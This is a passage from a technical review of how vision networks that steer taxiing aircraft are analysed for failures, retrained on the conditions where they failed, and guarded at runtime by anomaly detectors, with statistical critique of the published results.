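Even before there were any rules, the labeling revealed that all 450 test images showed cloudy daytime weather with good visibility, and that the only objects on the runway were lights. A network could do well on these images and still fail at dawn or under a clear sky.

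A rule's precision is the share of the images it selects that have the feature, and its recall is the share of the images with the feature that it selects. The rule for a visible shadow has three conditions. In the check, it had a precision of 100% and a recall of 69.2%, so it selected no images without a shadow but missed almost a third of those with one. It is good for collecting images with shadows, but a developer who used it to count them would get too low a total.

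Other rules did much worse, according to the figures that Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) reprint in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks: A Replication Study*:

| Feature | Conditions in the rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow visible | 3 | 100% | 69.2% |
| Centerline visible | 4 | 93.0% | 100% |
| Centerline not visible | 2 | 100% | 12.0% |
| Dark skid marks | 2 | 94.4% | 43.5% |
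| No skid marks | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Aircraft left of the line | 3 | 100% | 75.2% |
| Aircraft on the line | 6 | 13.5% | 45.5% |

The rule for "no skid marks" was perfect on the images it came from but wrong about every image it selected in the check. A decision tree can easily find a pattern that holds by chance when it has 160 neurons to choose from and only about 225 images to learn from.

The two centerline rules are a bigger practical problem. When Gopinath and colleagues applied them to all 2,000 test images, the rule for a visible line selected 1,822 and the rule for a missing line selected 79. If the first rule was as precise as in the check, about 130 of the 1,822 images had no visible line. The rules would then have mislabeled more of the images without a visible line than they labeled correctly.

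### Which features go with wrong estimates

TaxiNet was less accurate on images that the rules had labeled as showing a shadow or dark skid marks, and its estimates for a high share of those images did not meet the experts' definition of correct. It also did poorly when the centerline wasn't visible. Gopinath and colleagues combined features into rules about the output, which link a visible centerline, no shadow and an aircraft on the line to a correct estimate, and no visible centerline and an aircraft to the right of it, pointing away, to a wrong one. Chakraborty and Bansal found that a different network was also weaker when the aircraft was to the right of the centerline, which they attributed to the camera being on the right wing.

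"Correct" here means that, on a single image, the network's estimates are within 1 m of the true cross-track error (CTE) and 5 degrees of the true heading error (HE). This standard is loose for a moving aircraft. Under the control law that Cai and colleagues use, constant estimation errors at both limits, acting in the same direction, would put the aircraft about 4 m from the line even though every image counted as correct.

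The test images were probably also easy. TaxiNet's average errors on them were 0.37 m and 1.6 degrees, roughly a third and a fifth of those that Păsăreanu and colleagues report for Boeing's network. All the labeled images showed cloudy conditions, so the shadow rule is based on fainter shadows. It may not detect the sharp shadows of a clear afternoon, the kind that Fremont and colleagues found to matter.

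### Replications on digits and tissue samples

Formica and colleagues wanted to repeat the taxiing experiment but couldn't get the network, which belongs to Boeing. The original code wasn't public either, so they wrote their own version and tested it instead on networks that recognize handwritten digits or identify types of lymphoma, a blood cancer, in tissue images. The averages below for TaxiNet and for YOLOv4-Tiny, which detects objects on the road, come from the original study.

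| Network | Average precision | Average recall | Average conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 76.7% | 61.9% | 3.5 |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | 74.3% | 32.1% | 18.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 99.6% | 60.3% | 23.4 |
| Lymphoma types | 99.4% | 46.1% | 14.0 |

Precision was also high in the replication. When Formica and colleagues used other networks, training sets and features, precision changed little but recall changed a lot.

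This evidence supports the taxiing results less than it appears to. The replication used features such as "this is a 3" or "this is a 6 or a 9", which the network had already been trained to distinguish. Nobody trained TaxiNet to detect shadows, so its neurons may encode them much more weakly. The lymphoma images were also a favorable selection, since the researchers kept only those that a network had classified with a score above 95%.

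*Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) partly remedies the low recall by joining several rules for the same feature with "or". An image can follow only one path through a decision tree, so no two rules from the same tree match the same image, and their recalls add up. In the paper's worked example, one rule matches 2,900 of the 4,000 images with a feature and a second matches the remaining 1,100, so their combined recall is 100%.

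Combining rules also adds up their false alarms. The two rules wrongly select 31 and 221 images, so their combined precision is about 94%, compared with 99% for the first rule alone. Precision fell less in the actual tests, where combining the ten best rules lowered it by less than 1% and raised recall by about 26% on the digits and 31% on the lymphoma images.

Again, the tests did not include taxiing. The gain there could be smaller because each additional rule is based on fewer examples. The digit set has 60,000 training images to divide among the paths of a tree, while the taxiing study had about 225.

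### Patterns that predict a wrong estimate

Labeling by hand limits the analysis to features that someone thought of. In *Case Study*, Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues instead looked first for neuron patterns that go with wrong estimates, and then for what the images have in common. They used Prophecy, a program that learns such patterns with decision trees, on 13,885 images and what appears to be the same Boeing network. A neuron counts as "on" if its output is above zero and "off" otherwise.

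Prophecy found 396 patterns for correct estimates and 418 for wrong ones, each covering at least ten images. Here are two from the layer with 100 neurons:

- Neurons 33, 53, 64, 67 and 71 are off: the CTE estimate is within 1 m of the true value.
- Neurons 20 and 53 are on, and neurons 15, 25, 29, 49 and 95 are off: the CTE estimate is wrong by more than 1 m.

The first pattern covers 1,792 images. On a separate set of 2,777 images, the patterns for wrong estimates had a precision above 70%, and those for correct estimates had a higher precision. The set used to find the patterns is exactly five times the size of the separate set, which suggests that both came from one collection. If the split was random, nearly identical images from the same run would be in both sets, and the patterns would look more reliable than they are on a new run.

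Developers can't act on a list of neurons, so the researchers needed to see what the neurons were responding to. They made heat maps of the pixels that most affected the neurons in a pattern. A map for one image can highlight details specific to that image. A map averaged over 236 images highlighted almost nothing, because the same feature appears in different positions as the aircraft taxis. Averaging over shorter runs of consecutive images worked better.

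For correct estimates, the maps highlighted the space between the aircraft's nose and the centerline, which is a sensible place to read the CTE from. The maps for wrong estimates varied. In one stretch they highlighted a blue line, which Kadron and colleagues think probably interfered with the estimate. In another, the maps highlighted nothing, which the researchers take to mean that the network had no distinct feature to use.

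Grouping consecutive images also helps identify the failures that matter, since errors in a row do more harm than scattered ones. One pattern for wrong cross-track error (CTE) estimates covered 403 images, with up to 34 in a row.

Kadron and colleagues also tried to prove some patterns with the verifier Marabou. Boeing's network was too complex for it, so they used the small network of Julian and colleagues. For 33 of 111 stretches of at least five images, Marabou proved that the CTE estimate stays within 10 m for every image in a range around the stretch. This property limits only the estimate, so an aircraft in the grass with an estimate of zero would satisfy it. Boeing's network always satisfies it, because its code cuts off any estimate beyond 10 m.

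Patterns that predict wrong answers are harder to learn when failures are rare. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) show this in *Prophecy*, where they apply a newer version of the program to a large model that sorts photographs of cars and trucks. They had 97 misclassified photographs, each with more than 263,000 neuron outputs. The best rule for predicting a wrong answer was perfect on its training photographs but had 36% precision and 8% recall on new ones.

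### Modeling the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions

NASA's SYSAI describes failures without examining the network's internals. It finds the boundary between runs that meet the requirement and runs that don't, in terms of settings such as brightness or starting position. He, Yu and colleagues explain the method in *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*. SYSAI fits a statistical model to some initial runs, uses it to predict where the boundary lies, simulates new test conditions close to that prediction and updates the model. Most runs therefore test conditions where the outcome is uncertain. Finally, SYSAI fits simple geometric shapes to the boundary so that an engineer can understand it.

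He and colleagues tested a taxiing network from their industrial partner in the X-Plane flight simulator. In the first experiment, they varied the camera's brightness and contrast and always started the aircraft from the same place. The boundary between acceptable and failing settings was curved. The acceptable brightness therefore depended on the contrast, and separate limits for each would have misclassified some settings. Most of the failed runs veered left.

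A black square 10 pixels wide was placed at different positions on the image to stand for dirt or an insect on the lens. It made little difference in most positions, but near the horizon and near the front wheel it made the aircraft stray much farther from the line.

A third experiment varied the time of day in clear weather, with a limit of 40 feet (about 12 m) from the line. The network's training images came from 9 am. The success rate was high from 9 am to about 1 pm. It was lower before 9 am and dropped sharply after 1 pm, when the wing's shadow falls on the runway.

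These experiments differ in how well they isolate causes. Only the square changed between runs, so it caused the difference in results. The time of day changes several things at once, so He and colleagues based their explanation of the afternoon drop on what they saw in the pictures. Fremont and colleagues' test with the shadows switched off makes that explanation very likely right, but SYSAI's curve would look the same if the color of the light caused the drop.

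In one failed run of the brightness experiment, the aircraft never moved because its engine had run out of fuel. An automatic method that uses only the settings and the outcome would wrongly attribute this failure to the brightness set for that run.

### Grouping failures with language models

Models that can describe pictures in words might do what Fremont and colleagues did by eye. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) try this in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, with no list of features prepared in advance:

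1. Starting from the picture in which the failure happens, a program goes backward and forward through the recording and keeps a picture only if it differs enough from the last one kept.
2. A model that reads images and text (Gemini 2.5 Pro) summarizes what happened and proposes a cause.
3. A language model (OpenAI's o4-mini) sorts the proposed causes into groups and names them. It does this several times with differently worded instructions and then merges the results.
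4. The same model assigns each recording to a group and sets aside those that fit none.

They tested it on robots doing kitchen tasks, dashcam videos of car crashes and a robot finding its way through offices, but not on aircraft.

Experts had written down causes only for the kitchen recordings. The proposed cause matched the experts' in 76% of 100 simulated failures and about 57% of 30 real ones, as scored by a language model. The results depended heavily on which model proposed the cause, and the weakest of the five tested matched the experts in only 10% of the simulated failures. Newer models may do better.

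Taxiing failures could be harder to explain from a recording than a kitchen robot dropping a pot, which is visible in the video. When a taxiing network mistakes a side stripe for the centerline, the video shows only an aircraft turning toward the edge of a runway with several lines on it. Gupta and colleagues gave the model the robot's planned actions along with the pictures. For taxiing, it would probably help to add the estimated and true CTE for each picture.

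Even then, the model's output would only give a possible cause. For a set of recordings from clear afternoons, it would quite likely include the shadow. But agreement with experts means only that the output matches the cause a person would name, and a person looking at the same recordings can also be wrong.

### Dark rubber or a hidden line?

All of these methods find features that occur together with failure but may not cause it. For example, TaxiNet did badly on images with dark skid marks. On the runway that Torfah and colleagues tested, the marks also covered the centerline, so either the marks themselves or the hidden centerline could have misled the network.

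Invented numbers show how large the confusion can be. In this table, each cell gives the number of wrong estimates:

| | Line visible | Line hidden | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark rubber | 2 of 20 | 56 of 80 | 58 of 100 |
| No dark rubber | 9 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 16 of 100 |

The network is wrong on 10% of images where the line is visible and 70% where it is hidden, whether or not there is dark rubber. The error rate in the last column is more than three times as high with rubber only because the rubber usually hides the line.

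This comparison takes almost no work for anyone who has labels for both features. It fails if the real cause has no label, or if the labels are as unreliable as the rule for a missing centerline. Heat maps don't establish the cause either. If a heat map highlights a blue line, those pixels affect the neurons in the pattern, but the estimate might still be wrong without them. Gopinath and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that methods for linking neurons to concepts generally need a separate step, such as an intervention, to establish what causes the output.

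Rerunning the failed starts with two separate changes in the simulator would test whether the rubber causes failures by hiding the centerline. The first change repaints the centerline on top of the rubber. The second replaces the rubber with clean pavement but leaves the line out. If the aircraft tracks well after the first change and still fails after the second, the hidden line is the cause.

Editing the camera's images instead is quicker, but the edit itself can disturb the network, as the 10-pixel square did in some positions. A simple way to check for this is to put the same patch on a harmless part of the pavement.

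*SeFaR* (2026) describes a way to automate such tests. The method starts with images that a network handles correctly, changes one feature at a time and records which changes make the output wrong. The features form a tree, so when a broad feature is linked to a failure, the method tests narrower ones. For taxiing, "shadow" might split into the aircraft's own shadow and shadows of buildings. These tests show that a feature can cause a failure, but showing that it caused the failures already found requires removing it from those runs and repeating them.

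A wrong label doesn't always ruin the retraining. If a team collects more images from the stretch with the rubber, those images will include hidden lines whatever the team believes about the cause. A wrong label does harm when the team uses it to generate new images. Pictures with dark rubber next to a clearly visible line would match the description "dark skid marks", but they wouldn't teach the network how to steer when the line is hidden.

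## Retraining the network on the conditions where it failed

Fremont and colleagues first tried retraining in a way that did not require diagnosing the failures. They sampled new scenes from the Scenic program they had used to search for failures, took one image from each scene, and trained a new network on those images. The program covers all daylight hours, every cloud type and the whole runway.

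They then trained two more networks. One used images from the same ranges, but with Halton sampling to spread the scenes evenly. The other used images weighted toward the intersection and the start of the runway, where tracking was still poor. Every training set was the same size as Boeing's original, and the training settings were identical, so the amount of data can't explain the differences between the networks.

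| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Broad, random sampling | 82% | 3.9% |
| Broad, Halton sampling | 83% | 0.6% |
| Weighted toward the intersection and runway start | 86% | 0.5% |

The requirement is the weaker one, which gives the aircraft 10 seconds to come within 1.5 m of the centerline.

### What the broad images repaired

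Retraining on the broad images removed the effects of time of day and cloud. The retrained network tracked the line equally well all day, both overall and within each cloud type.

The new networks had some advantage in the test because their training images came from the same program as the test runs. The rise from 55% to 82% therefore shows the effect of training on images that match the test conditions, and is weak evidence of how a network would perform at an airport that wasn't in its training images.

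Broad images did not repair the intersection. Even the network trained on Halton samples still tracked badly there.

### Half of the images from one fifth of the runway

For the weighted training set, Fremont and colleagues changed one thing in the Scenic program, the probability of each starting distance:

| Stretch of runway | Share of broad images | Share of weighted images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
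| 0–400 m | 20% | 35% | 1.75 times as many |
| 400–1,200 m | 40% | 10% | A quarter as many |
| 1,200–1,600 m | 20% | 50% | 2.5 times as many |
| 1,600–2,000 m | 20% | 5% | A quarter as many |

Tracking near the intersection improved a lot. The aircraft rarely left the runway there, though it was still typically several meters from the line. Over the rest of the runway, tracking was worse than with either of the broad image sets. That is unsurprising, since 60% of the runway now supplied only 15% of the images. Fremont and colleagues suggest that further progress may need larger training sets, which could add images of the intersection without removing any others.

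The weighted images probably did little to keep the aircraft on the pavement. If the Halton network also had 4,000 test runs, it left the runway in only about 24 of them. Even if all 24 were among the roughly 300 runs that would have started between 1,350 and 1,500 m, about 92% of the runs from that stretch stayed on the pavement. The weighted images must mainly have brought the aircraft closer to the line.

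An aircraft that strays several meters still violates the 1.5 m requirement. If no runs from that stretch passed before and just under half passed afterward, the overall pass rate would rise by less than 4 percentage points. That could barely account for the rise from 83% to 86%, so the extra images from the start of the runway probably helped too.

### Which differences could be chance

Fremont and colleagues give about 4,000 test runs for the network trained on broad random images. Assuming the same number for the others, the standard error of the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ is

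√( p₁(1 − p₁) / 4,000 + p₂(1 − p₂) / 4,000 )

The standard error of the difference between 83% and 86% is 0.81 percentage points, so the 3-point gap is 3.7 standard errors. Two equally good networks would differ by at least that much about once in 5,000 comparisons. The published rates are rounded, so the gap could be as small as 2 points, but even that would be hard to attribute to chance.

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
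|---|---|---|
| Met the requirement: 82% and 83% | 1 | −0.7 to 2.7 |
| Met the requirement: 83% and 86% | 3 | 1.4 to 4.6 |
| Left the runway: 3.9% and 0.6% | 3.3 | 2.7 to 3.9 |
| Left the runway: 0.6% and 0.5% | 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.4 |

The last row compares about 24 runs with about 20. More than half the time, two equally good networks would differ by at least that much. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 0.6% and 0.5%, a team would need about 86,000 runs, or a month of simulated taxiing, per network.

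These intervals apply to the particular networks, and the published results include only one network for each way of choosing images. Training starts from random values, so two networks trained on the same images can turn out differently. Chakraborty and colleagues trained five taxiing networks that differed only in their starting values, and the five disagreed in some places on the runway. The Halton network did leave the runway less often than the one trained on random samples, but it is much less certain that Halton sampling was the reason. Finding out would require training several networks of each type.

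### Letting the search choose the training images

Fremont and colleagues wrote the weighted program by hand after seeing on a plot where the aircraft went wrong. They also showed that cross-entropy sampling could find those places automatically.

A simple version of the method divides the runway into ten 200 m stretches, each with a 10% probability of being where a run starts. Whenever a run fails, the method reduces every probability by a tenth of its value and adds the freed 10 percentage points to the stretch where the run started. That stretch has a probability of 19% after one failure and 27.1% after a second failure there. The search then starts more runs from that stretch, which produces more failures there and raises its probability further.

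In the real search, on the network trained on broad random images, the probabilities after about 1,200 runs were roughly:

- 1,400–1,600 m: 79%
- 1,200–1,400 m: 16%
- 0–200 m: 5%
- everywhere else: 1% in total

These are the places where that network tracked worst, so the method is good at locating trouble, but it gives a distorted picture of the failures because the feedback exaggerates the worst stretch. The network failed in 18% of its ordinary test runs. Only 10% of those runs started between 1,400 and 1,600 m, so even if all of them had failed, they would account for 10 of the 18 percentage points. At least 44% of the failures therefore started somewhere else, but the learned distribution gives all other places combined only about a fifth of the probability. A training set drawn from it would contain very few images of the moderately difficult conditions that cause many of the remaining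 failures.

### A shortcut that made the network worse

Training a new network from scratch for every failure is slow, so Fremont and colleagues instead continued training the network that had been trained on broad random images. They added 20% more images to its training and validation sets and trained it for another 20 epochs (passes through the training images). They tried three types of added images.

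| Added images | Runs that met the requirement |
|---|---|
| None (the starting network) | 82% |
| More images from the broad program | 85% |
| Images from the learned failure distribution | 82% |
| Images from the intersection only (1,350–1,550 m) | 73% |

Retraining on general images helped most. Retraining on intersection images, which targeted the worst known problem, made the network 9 points worse than before. If these networks also had about 4,000 test runs each, chance variation in the test can't explain a drop of that size.

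The proportions don't support the explanation that the intersection images crowded out the others. The stretch from 1,350 to 1,550 m supplies 10% of the broad images, and the shortcut of adding 20% more images from that stretch raises its share to 30 / 120, or 25%. The stretch has the same share in the weighted training set, which gave the best network of all. The shortcut also kept all the earlier images of the rest of the runway, while the weighted set had only a quarter as many from most of it.

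Fremont and colleagues don't explain the drop, so any explanation is conjecture. One difference is that the weighted network learned from all its images together from the start, while the shortcut adjusted a network that had already learned the broad images. The new images probably caused the largest errors at first, and correcting those errors may have undone some of what the network had learned.

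The validation images also differed. Developers use these to monitor training and often to decide which version of a network to keep. The weighted network had the ordinary broad validation set, but the shortcut added intersection images to the validation set as well. If the added images influenced the choice, they would have favored a version that did well at the intersection at the expense of other places.

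Chance variation in training could also have affected the results. The images from the learned distribution were almost as concentrated, with about 95% between 1,200 and 1,600 m, yet the network retrained on them did 9 points better. Training several networks from scratch on the enlarged sets would help separate these explanations. If they all did well, continued training would be the likely cause.

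The 85% from general images is too close to the weighted network's 86% to call either one better. By this measure, increasing the number of ordinary images by a fifth helped about as much as weighting the set toward known failures. For the shortcut networks, the paper doesn't give the share of runs that left the runway, so they can't be compared on that.

### Continued training that worked

Chakraborty and colleagues had more success when they continued training a different taxiing network. They used their map of failing starting positions to select images from the unsafe region of the runway at Grant County, in clear weather in the morning and at night. They labeled each image with the true CTE and HE, added these images to the network's original public training images, and trained it further with the same settings.

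After retraining, the region of starting conditions that led to failure shrank by 20%. In a test on a runway at Atlanta's airport, the average error of the network's estimates across 125 random runs fell by 10%.

Part of the 20% improvement may come from training the network on images of the same places the map covers, so the Atlanta result is better evidence of a general improvement. However, the improvement there was small, and average error is a poor measure of how many aircraft stay on the pavement. Some starts at the edge of the runway fail even with perfect estimates, so retraining could not have eliminated the failure region.

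At Atlanta, the retrained network did worse than the old one from some starting positions. The paper describes this as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills because new training changes the internal values those skills depend on. The aircraft also left the Atlanta runway where another runway merges from the right, a situation the added images did not include.

The researchers had to repeat the failure images in the training set because there were too few to affect the training otherwise, but repeating them too often could have made the network forget more of what it had already learned. They also had the original training images, which an outside team often won't have. Without those images, continued training would use only failures, and the network would probably forget much more.

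Gupta and colleagues report a larger gain from targeted images for a robot that navigates offices. They collected 40,000 extra examples in places similar to those where it had failed, such as near featureless walls and thin objects. Further training on these examples reduced its failure rate from 46% to 18%, while the same number collected evenly across the building reduced it only to 34%.

This is the opposite of what happened with the taxiing shortcut. One possible reason is that the robot's extra examples covered several kinds of failure in many places, while the worst shortcut used a single stretch of runway. A network can also learn to recognize a thin object because it is visible in the picture, whereas the markings at the runway intersection are hidden. The paper describes the robot's gain as an improvement in conditions where it had often failed, so the robot could have become worse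 elsewhere.

### Giving dangerous errors more weight

All of these methods choose images from places where the system fails. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, instead look for states where a wrong estimate would do the most damage. Their risk function ρ(s, ε) is the expected future cost if the network makes the error ε in state s. They can average this cost over all outcomes or, more cautiously, over only the worst ones.

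The risk function has two uses. In the first, they add the risk to the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce:

new loss = usual loss + λ · ρ(s, estimate − s)

The number λ sets how much the risk counts. The usual loss penalizes 2 m errors to the left and right equally, while the new loss penalizes the error in the more dangerous direction more heavily.

Corso and colleagues illustrate this with a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. If the pendulum leans slightly and the network overestimates the angle, the motor pushes too hard, but in the right direction. If the network instead estimates that the pendulum is upright, the motor doesn't push at all and the pendulum may fall. With the new loss, the average time before the pendulum fell rose from 234 steps to 492, out of a maximum of 500.

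In the second use, they collect more images from states with a high weight w:

w(s) = (highest risk from any error in state s) − (risk in state s with no error)

The subtraction gives almost no weight to states that are dangerous whatever the network does. A pendulum already falling too fast to save has a high risk but a weight near zero, because training on more images of it wouldn't help. When trained on only 50 images, the network kept the pendulum up for an average of 152 steps if the images were chosen evenly, and for all 500 steps in every trial if they were chosen by weight in the best setting. Considering only the very worst outcomes reduced performance, probably because almost every state then seems unrecoverable.

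The main experiment tested collision avoidance in the air, where a network has to spot another aircraft in a camera image. In 1,000 simulated encounters, choosing the images by weight reduced near-collisions by 33%, and adding the new loss brought the reduction to 37%. The new loss alone helped only slightly.

After retraining, the network detected 39% of aircraft, up from 38%, and its false alarm rate also barely changed. But it detected more of the aircraft that mattered, mainly those for which there was just enough time to turn away, and the overall detection rate doesn't show this improvement.

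The method hasn't been tested on taxiing in that paper, but the taxiing equations show how much would depend on the definition of cost. Take the earlier example of a single image on which the estimates are wrong by 9 m and 10 degrees. For the aircraft that starts 9 m from the line and points outward, that error makes the difference between staying on the runway and leaving it. It moves an aircraft that starts on the line only about 1.7 m to the side. If this is the only possible error, the weights are:

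| Cost of a run | Weight of the start 9 m out | Weight of the start on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the aircraft leaves the runway, otherwise 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 1 if it is ever more than 1.5 m from the line, otherwise 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

Developers using the 10 m limit would collect images near the edge of the runway, while those using Boeing's limit would collect them in the middle. A team that cares about both limits needs a cost function that includes both.

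*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) includes safety in the training of a taxiing network in a different way. Its network first learns to imitate a well-tuned PID controller, and it produces the control command directly from the image. Because it has no separate CTE and HE estimates, developers can't find the cause of a failure by replacing those estimates with the true values.

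### Picking the luckiest network

Newer work repeats the cycle of testing and retraining many times. Rasul and Yoon (2026), in *Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes*, do this for a network that finds the landing pad for a drone. They vary how strongly the training program rescales and brightens its images, retrain the network for each combination, and simulate 10 landings. They then use a statistical model to choose the next combination.

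At noon, the model's first estimate of the success rate for the best combination was 93%, with a 95% interval from 67% to 100%. After 25 more rounds, the estimate was 87%, with an interval from 75% to 95%. At night, the estimate fell from 93% to 82% in 35 rounds.

The early estimates were probably too high because a network can score well on a few landings by luck. A network that succeeds 80% of the time has about a one in nine chance of landing successfully 10 times out of 10. Among 30 such networks, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 97%. Rasul and Yoon reduce this problem by combining the results of similar settings, but a team that keeps only the highest scorer will overestimate that network's success rate. The team should retest the network on runs that weren't used to choose it.

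*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a training cycle for driving models that would also suit taxiing. The cycle starts with equal numbers of training scenes for each combination of condition and difficulty. After each round of training, a fixed development set is used to choose which version of the model to keep, and the number of new scenes for each combination depends on its failure rate. Unlike the learned failure distribution, this procedure measures every combination in every round, so a condition that gets worse can receive more images in the next round.

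### A procedure for retraining

The following steps would have caught most of the problems above.

1. Fix the test set before collecting new images. Store the exact starting positions, times and weather, along with the requirement, and keep these runs out of training. Set aside a separate development set for choosing between networks.
2. Run the old network on the test set and record every result, including how far the aircraft strayed and whether it left the runway.
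3. Train on broad images first. If a failure remains, add images of it without removing images of other conditions, and include some from other runways with the same feature.
4. Train several networks from scratch for each set of images. Try continued training as a separate option, with the original images included and an unchanged validation set.
5. Choose a network on the development set, then run it once on the test set.
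6. Compare the results for every hour, cloud type and stretch of runway. The 300 or so runs that start near the intersection are too few to reliably detect a drop from 90% to 85%, which takes about 700 runs per network. Conditions that matter need their own tests.
7. List the runs that the old network passed and the new one failed. In 4,000 runs, a rise from 83% to 86% could mean 120 repaired runs and no new failures, or 420 repaired runs and 300 new failures.
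8. Search for failures again from the beginning. The stored test set may contain no example of a problem that the retraining has created.

If the last three steps reveal losses, the next round of training should cover the conditions where the new failures occurred. The team should render fresh images of those conditions and keep the exact test runs out of training. Once the team has used test results to decide what data to collect, that test set has become a development set, and the next network needs a new test set.

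## Detecting unreliable images while the aircraft is moving

Retraining doesn't remove every failure. Fremont and colleagues' best network still broke the requirement in 14% of runs, and a new runway can have a marking that no training image contained. One way to handle the remaining failures is to add an anomaly detector, a second model that checks each image during taxiing and flags those likely to lead to a failure. When it flags one, a fallback controller does something more cautious, such as slowing the aircraft.

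Many wrong estimates never lead to a failure, so it is hard to decide which images the detector should flag. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) therefore labels each image by where the aircraft would end up rather than by how wrong the estimate was.

### Learning from 240,000 labeled images

The researchers computed 12 BRTs, each the set of starting states from which the aircraft leaves the runway within 8 seconds. There was one for each combination of three airports (Grant County, Atlanta and Eielson in Alaska), two times of day (9 am and 9 pm) and two cloud conditions (clear and overcast). For each combination, they drew 20,000 random states and rendered what the camera would see from each one. They labeled a picture "failing" if its state was inside the BRT and "safe" otherwise, so nobody had to label images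 by hand.

They then trained EfficientNet-B0, a compact image classifier, to predict the label from the picture alone. Training took about an hour on one graphics card. During taxiing, the detector needs neither the BRT nor the aircraft's true position.

The test images were from 5 pm, a time of day not in the training data, and included two new airports, Newark and San Francisco. Recall here is the share of failing images that the detector flags, and accuracy is the share of all images it labels correctly.

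| Airport | In training? | Recall, clear | Recall, overcast | Accuracy, clear | Accuracy, overcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | Yes | 91.5% | 92.2% | 95.9% | 97.0% |
| Atlanta | Yes | 97.4% | 95.9% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| Eielson | Yes | 93.2% | 93.7% | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| Newark | No | 96.3% | 94.2% | 96.3% | 96.7% |
| San Francisco | No | 90.3% | 90.6% | 89.7% | 90.6% |

(The original table labels the clear columns "cloudy". The text lists the conditions as clear and overcast, and the group's 2024 table has "clear", so "cloudy" is almost certainly a slip.)

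Recall was lowest at San Francisco, but an unfamiliar airport can't be the only difficulty, because Newark did better than Grant County.

The detector flagged pictures taken near the runway's edge and pictures with markings that the taxiing network mistook for the centerline. It also flagged one view by day but not at night, when lights along the centerline helped the network estimate the aircraft's position. Chakraborty and Bansal had had to inspect images by hand to find such patterns.

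### What 90% recall means for 1,000 failing images

At 90% recall, the detector misses 100 of 1,000 failing images. The number of aircraft that would leave the runway can't be inferred from this, because the test images came from unrelated states. A moving aircraft produces a stream of images, and the system processes 25 a second. If the 100 misses were scattered over 100 runs, the detector would probably catch the failure in each run on the next image, 0.04 seconds later. If they all came from one run, the detector would miss four seconds of it, or 20 m of taxiing.

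It also matters which images the detector misses. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 show the aircraft too close to the edge and 100 show a misleading marking. A detector that caught all of the first group and none of the second would still have 90% recall. Gupta and colleagues don't report recall separately for each cause of failure, and anyone who builds such a detector should measure it that way.

The detector made two kinds of mistake. Most were close to the boundary of the BRT, where mistakes are hard to avoid because two almost identical images can have different labels. The more worrying kind occurred on a test runway whose yellow lines confused the taxiing network. The detector was poor at predicting these failures because no training runway had yellow lines.

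Recall doesn't measure false alarms, but the table has enough data to estimate them. At San Francisco, recall and accuracy are both about 90%, so the detector must also label about 90% of the safe images correctly and wrongly flag about 10%. At Grant County, where about a quarter of the states fail, the same reasoning gives a false-alarm rate of about 2.6% in clear weather.

### Choosing a threshold for 99.5% recall

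The classifier's output is a probability that the picture is failing, and a developer has to choose the probability at which it raises an alarm. In their 2024 follow-up, Chakraborty and colleagues chose it by conformal prediction, a method that uses a separate set of labeled examples to put a guarantee on a model's output:

1. Collect failing images that the classifier has not trained on.
2. Record the probability that the classifier assigns to each one.
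3. Set the threshold so that 99.5% of these images, with a small correction for the size of the set, are at or above it.

A new failing image from the same conditions then has at least a 99.5% chance of triggering an alarm. The resulting threshold was 1.9%, so the detector raised an alarm unless it gave the image more than a 98% probability of being safe.

| Threshold | Average recall | Average accuracy | Accuracy at San Francisco, overcast |
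|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.0% | 94.3% | 82.1% |
| 1.9%, from the calibration images | 99.2% | 89.8% | 70.1% |
| Recalibrated with images from the test conditions | 99.5% | 87.3% | 64.8% |

The last setting caught 99.9% of the failing images at San Francisco under overcast skies, so nearly all of its mistakes there were false alarms. These false alarms made up 35% of all the images and a larger share of the safe ones.

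The guarantee also applies only to images like those in the calibration set, which included no images from the evening or from either new airport. At Newark, recall with the 1.9% threshold was 98.1% in clear weather and 98.8% under overcast skies. Even at Grant County, it was only 98.3% under overcast skies. Recalibration raised average recall to 99.5%, but it requires labeled images from the new conditions, so someone has to map the failures there first.

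### Slowing down by 0.01 m/s per picture

In both studies, the fallback reduces the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s for each flagged picture, and the normal controller resumes as soon as a picture passes as safe. If the alarms continue, the aircraft eventually stops. The detector lowers the processing rate from 33 to 25 pictures a second, which is still fast enough for taxiing.

In one test at Grant County, the fallback reduced the share of states inside the BRT, from which the aircraft would leave the runway, from 25.75% to 18.24%. With the 2024 detector, the share fell to 14.83%.

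These are reductions of 29% and 42%, which are small for detectors that flag more than 90% of failing images. The fallback is probably the weak part. At 25 images a second, an aircraft moving at 5 m/s needs 500 flagged images to stop, which takes 20 seconds and 50 m. Braking at 1 m/s² would stop it in 5 seconds and 12.5 m. If the aircraft points 10 degrees outward and doesn't turn, it moves 8.7 m toward the edge with the fallback and 2.2 m with the harder braking.

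Part of the improvement may also come from how the test counts failures. On the same path, an aircraft that would have left the runway after 7 seconds leaves it after about 9 seconds if it slows at this rate. If the calculation stops at 8 seconds, the run counts as safe.

The equations of motion also contribute to the fallback's benefit. In Gupta and colleagues' model, the turn rate doesn't depend on speed, so a slower aircraft turns more tightly. In Cai and colleagues' equations, the turn rate is proportional to speed, so an aircraft that slows down without stopping follows almost the same path more slowly. Repeating the test with those equations and a longer time limit would show how much of the benefit remains.

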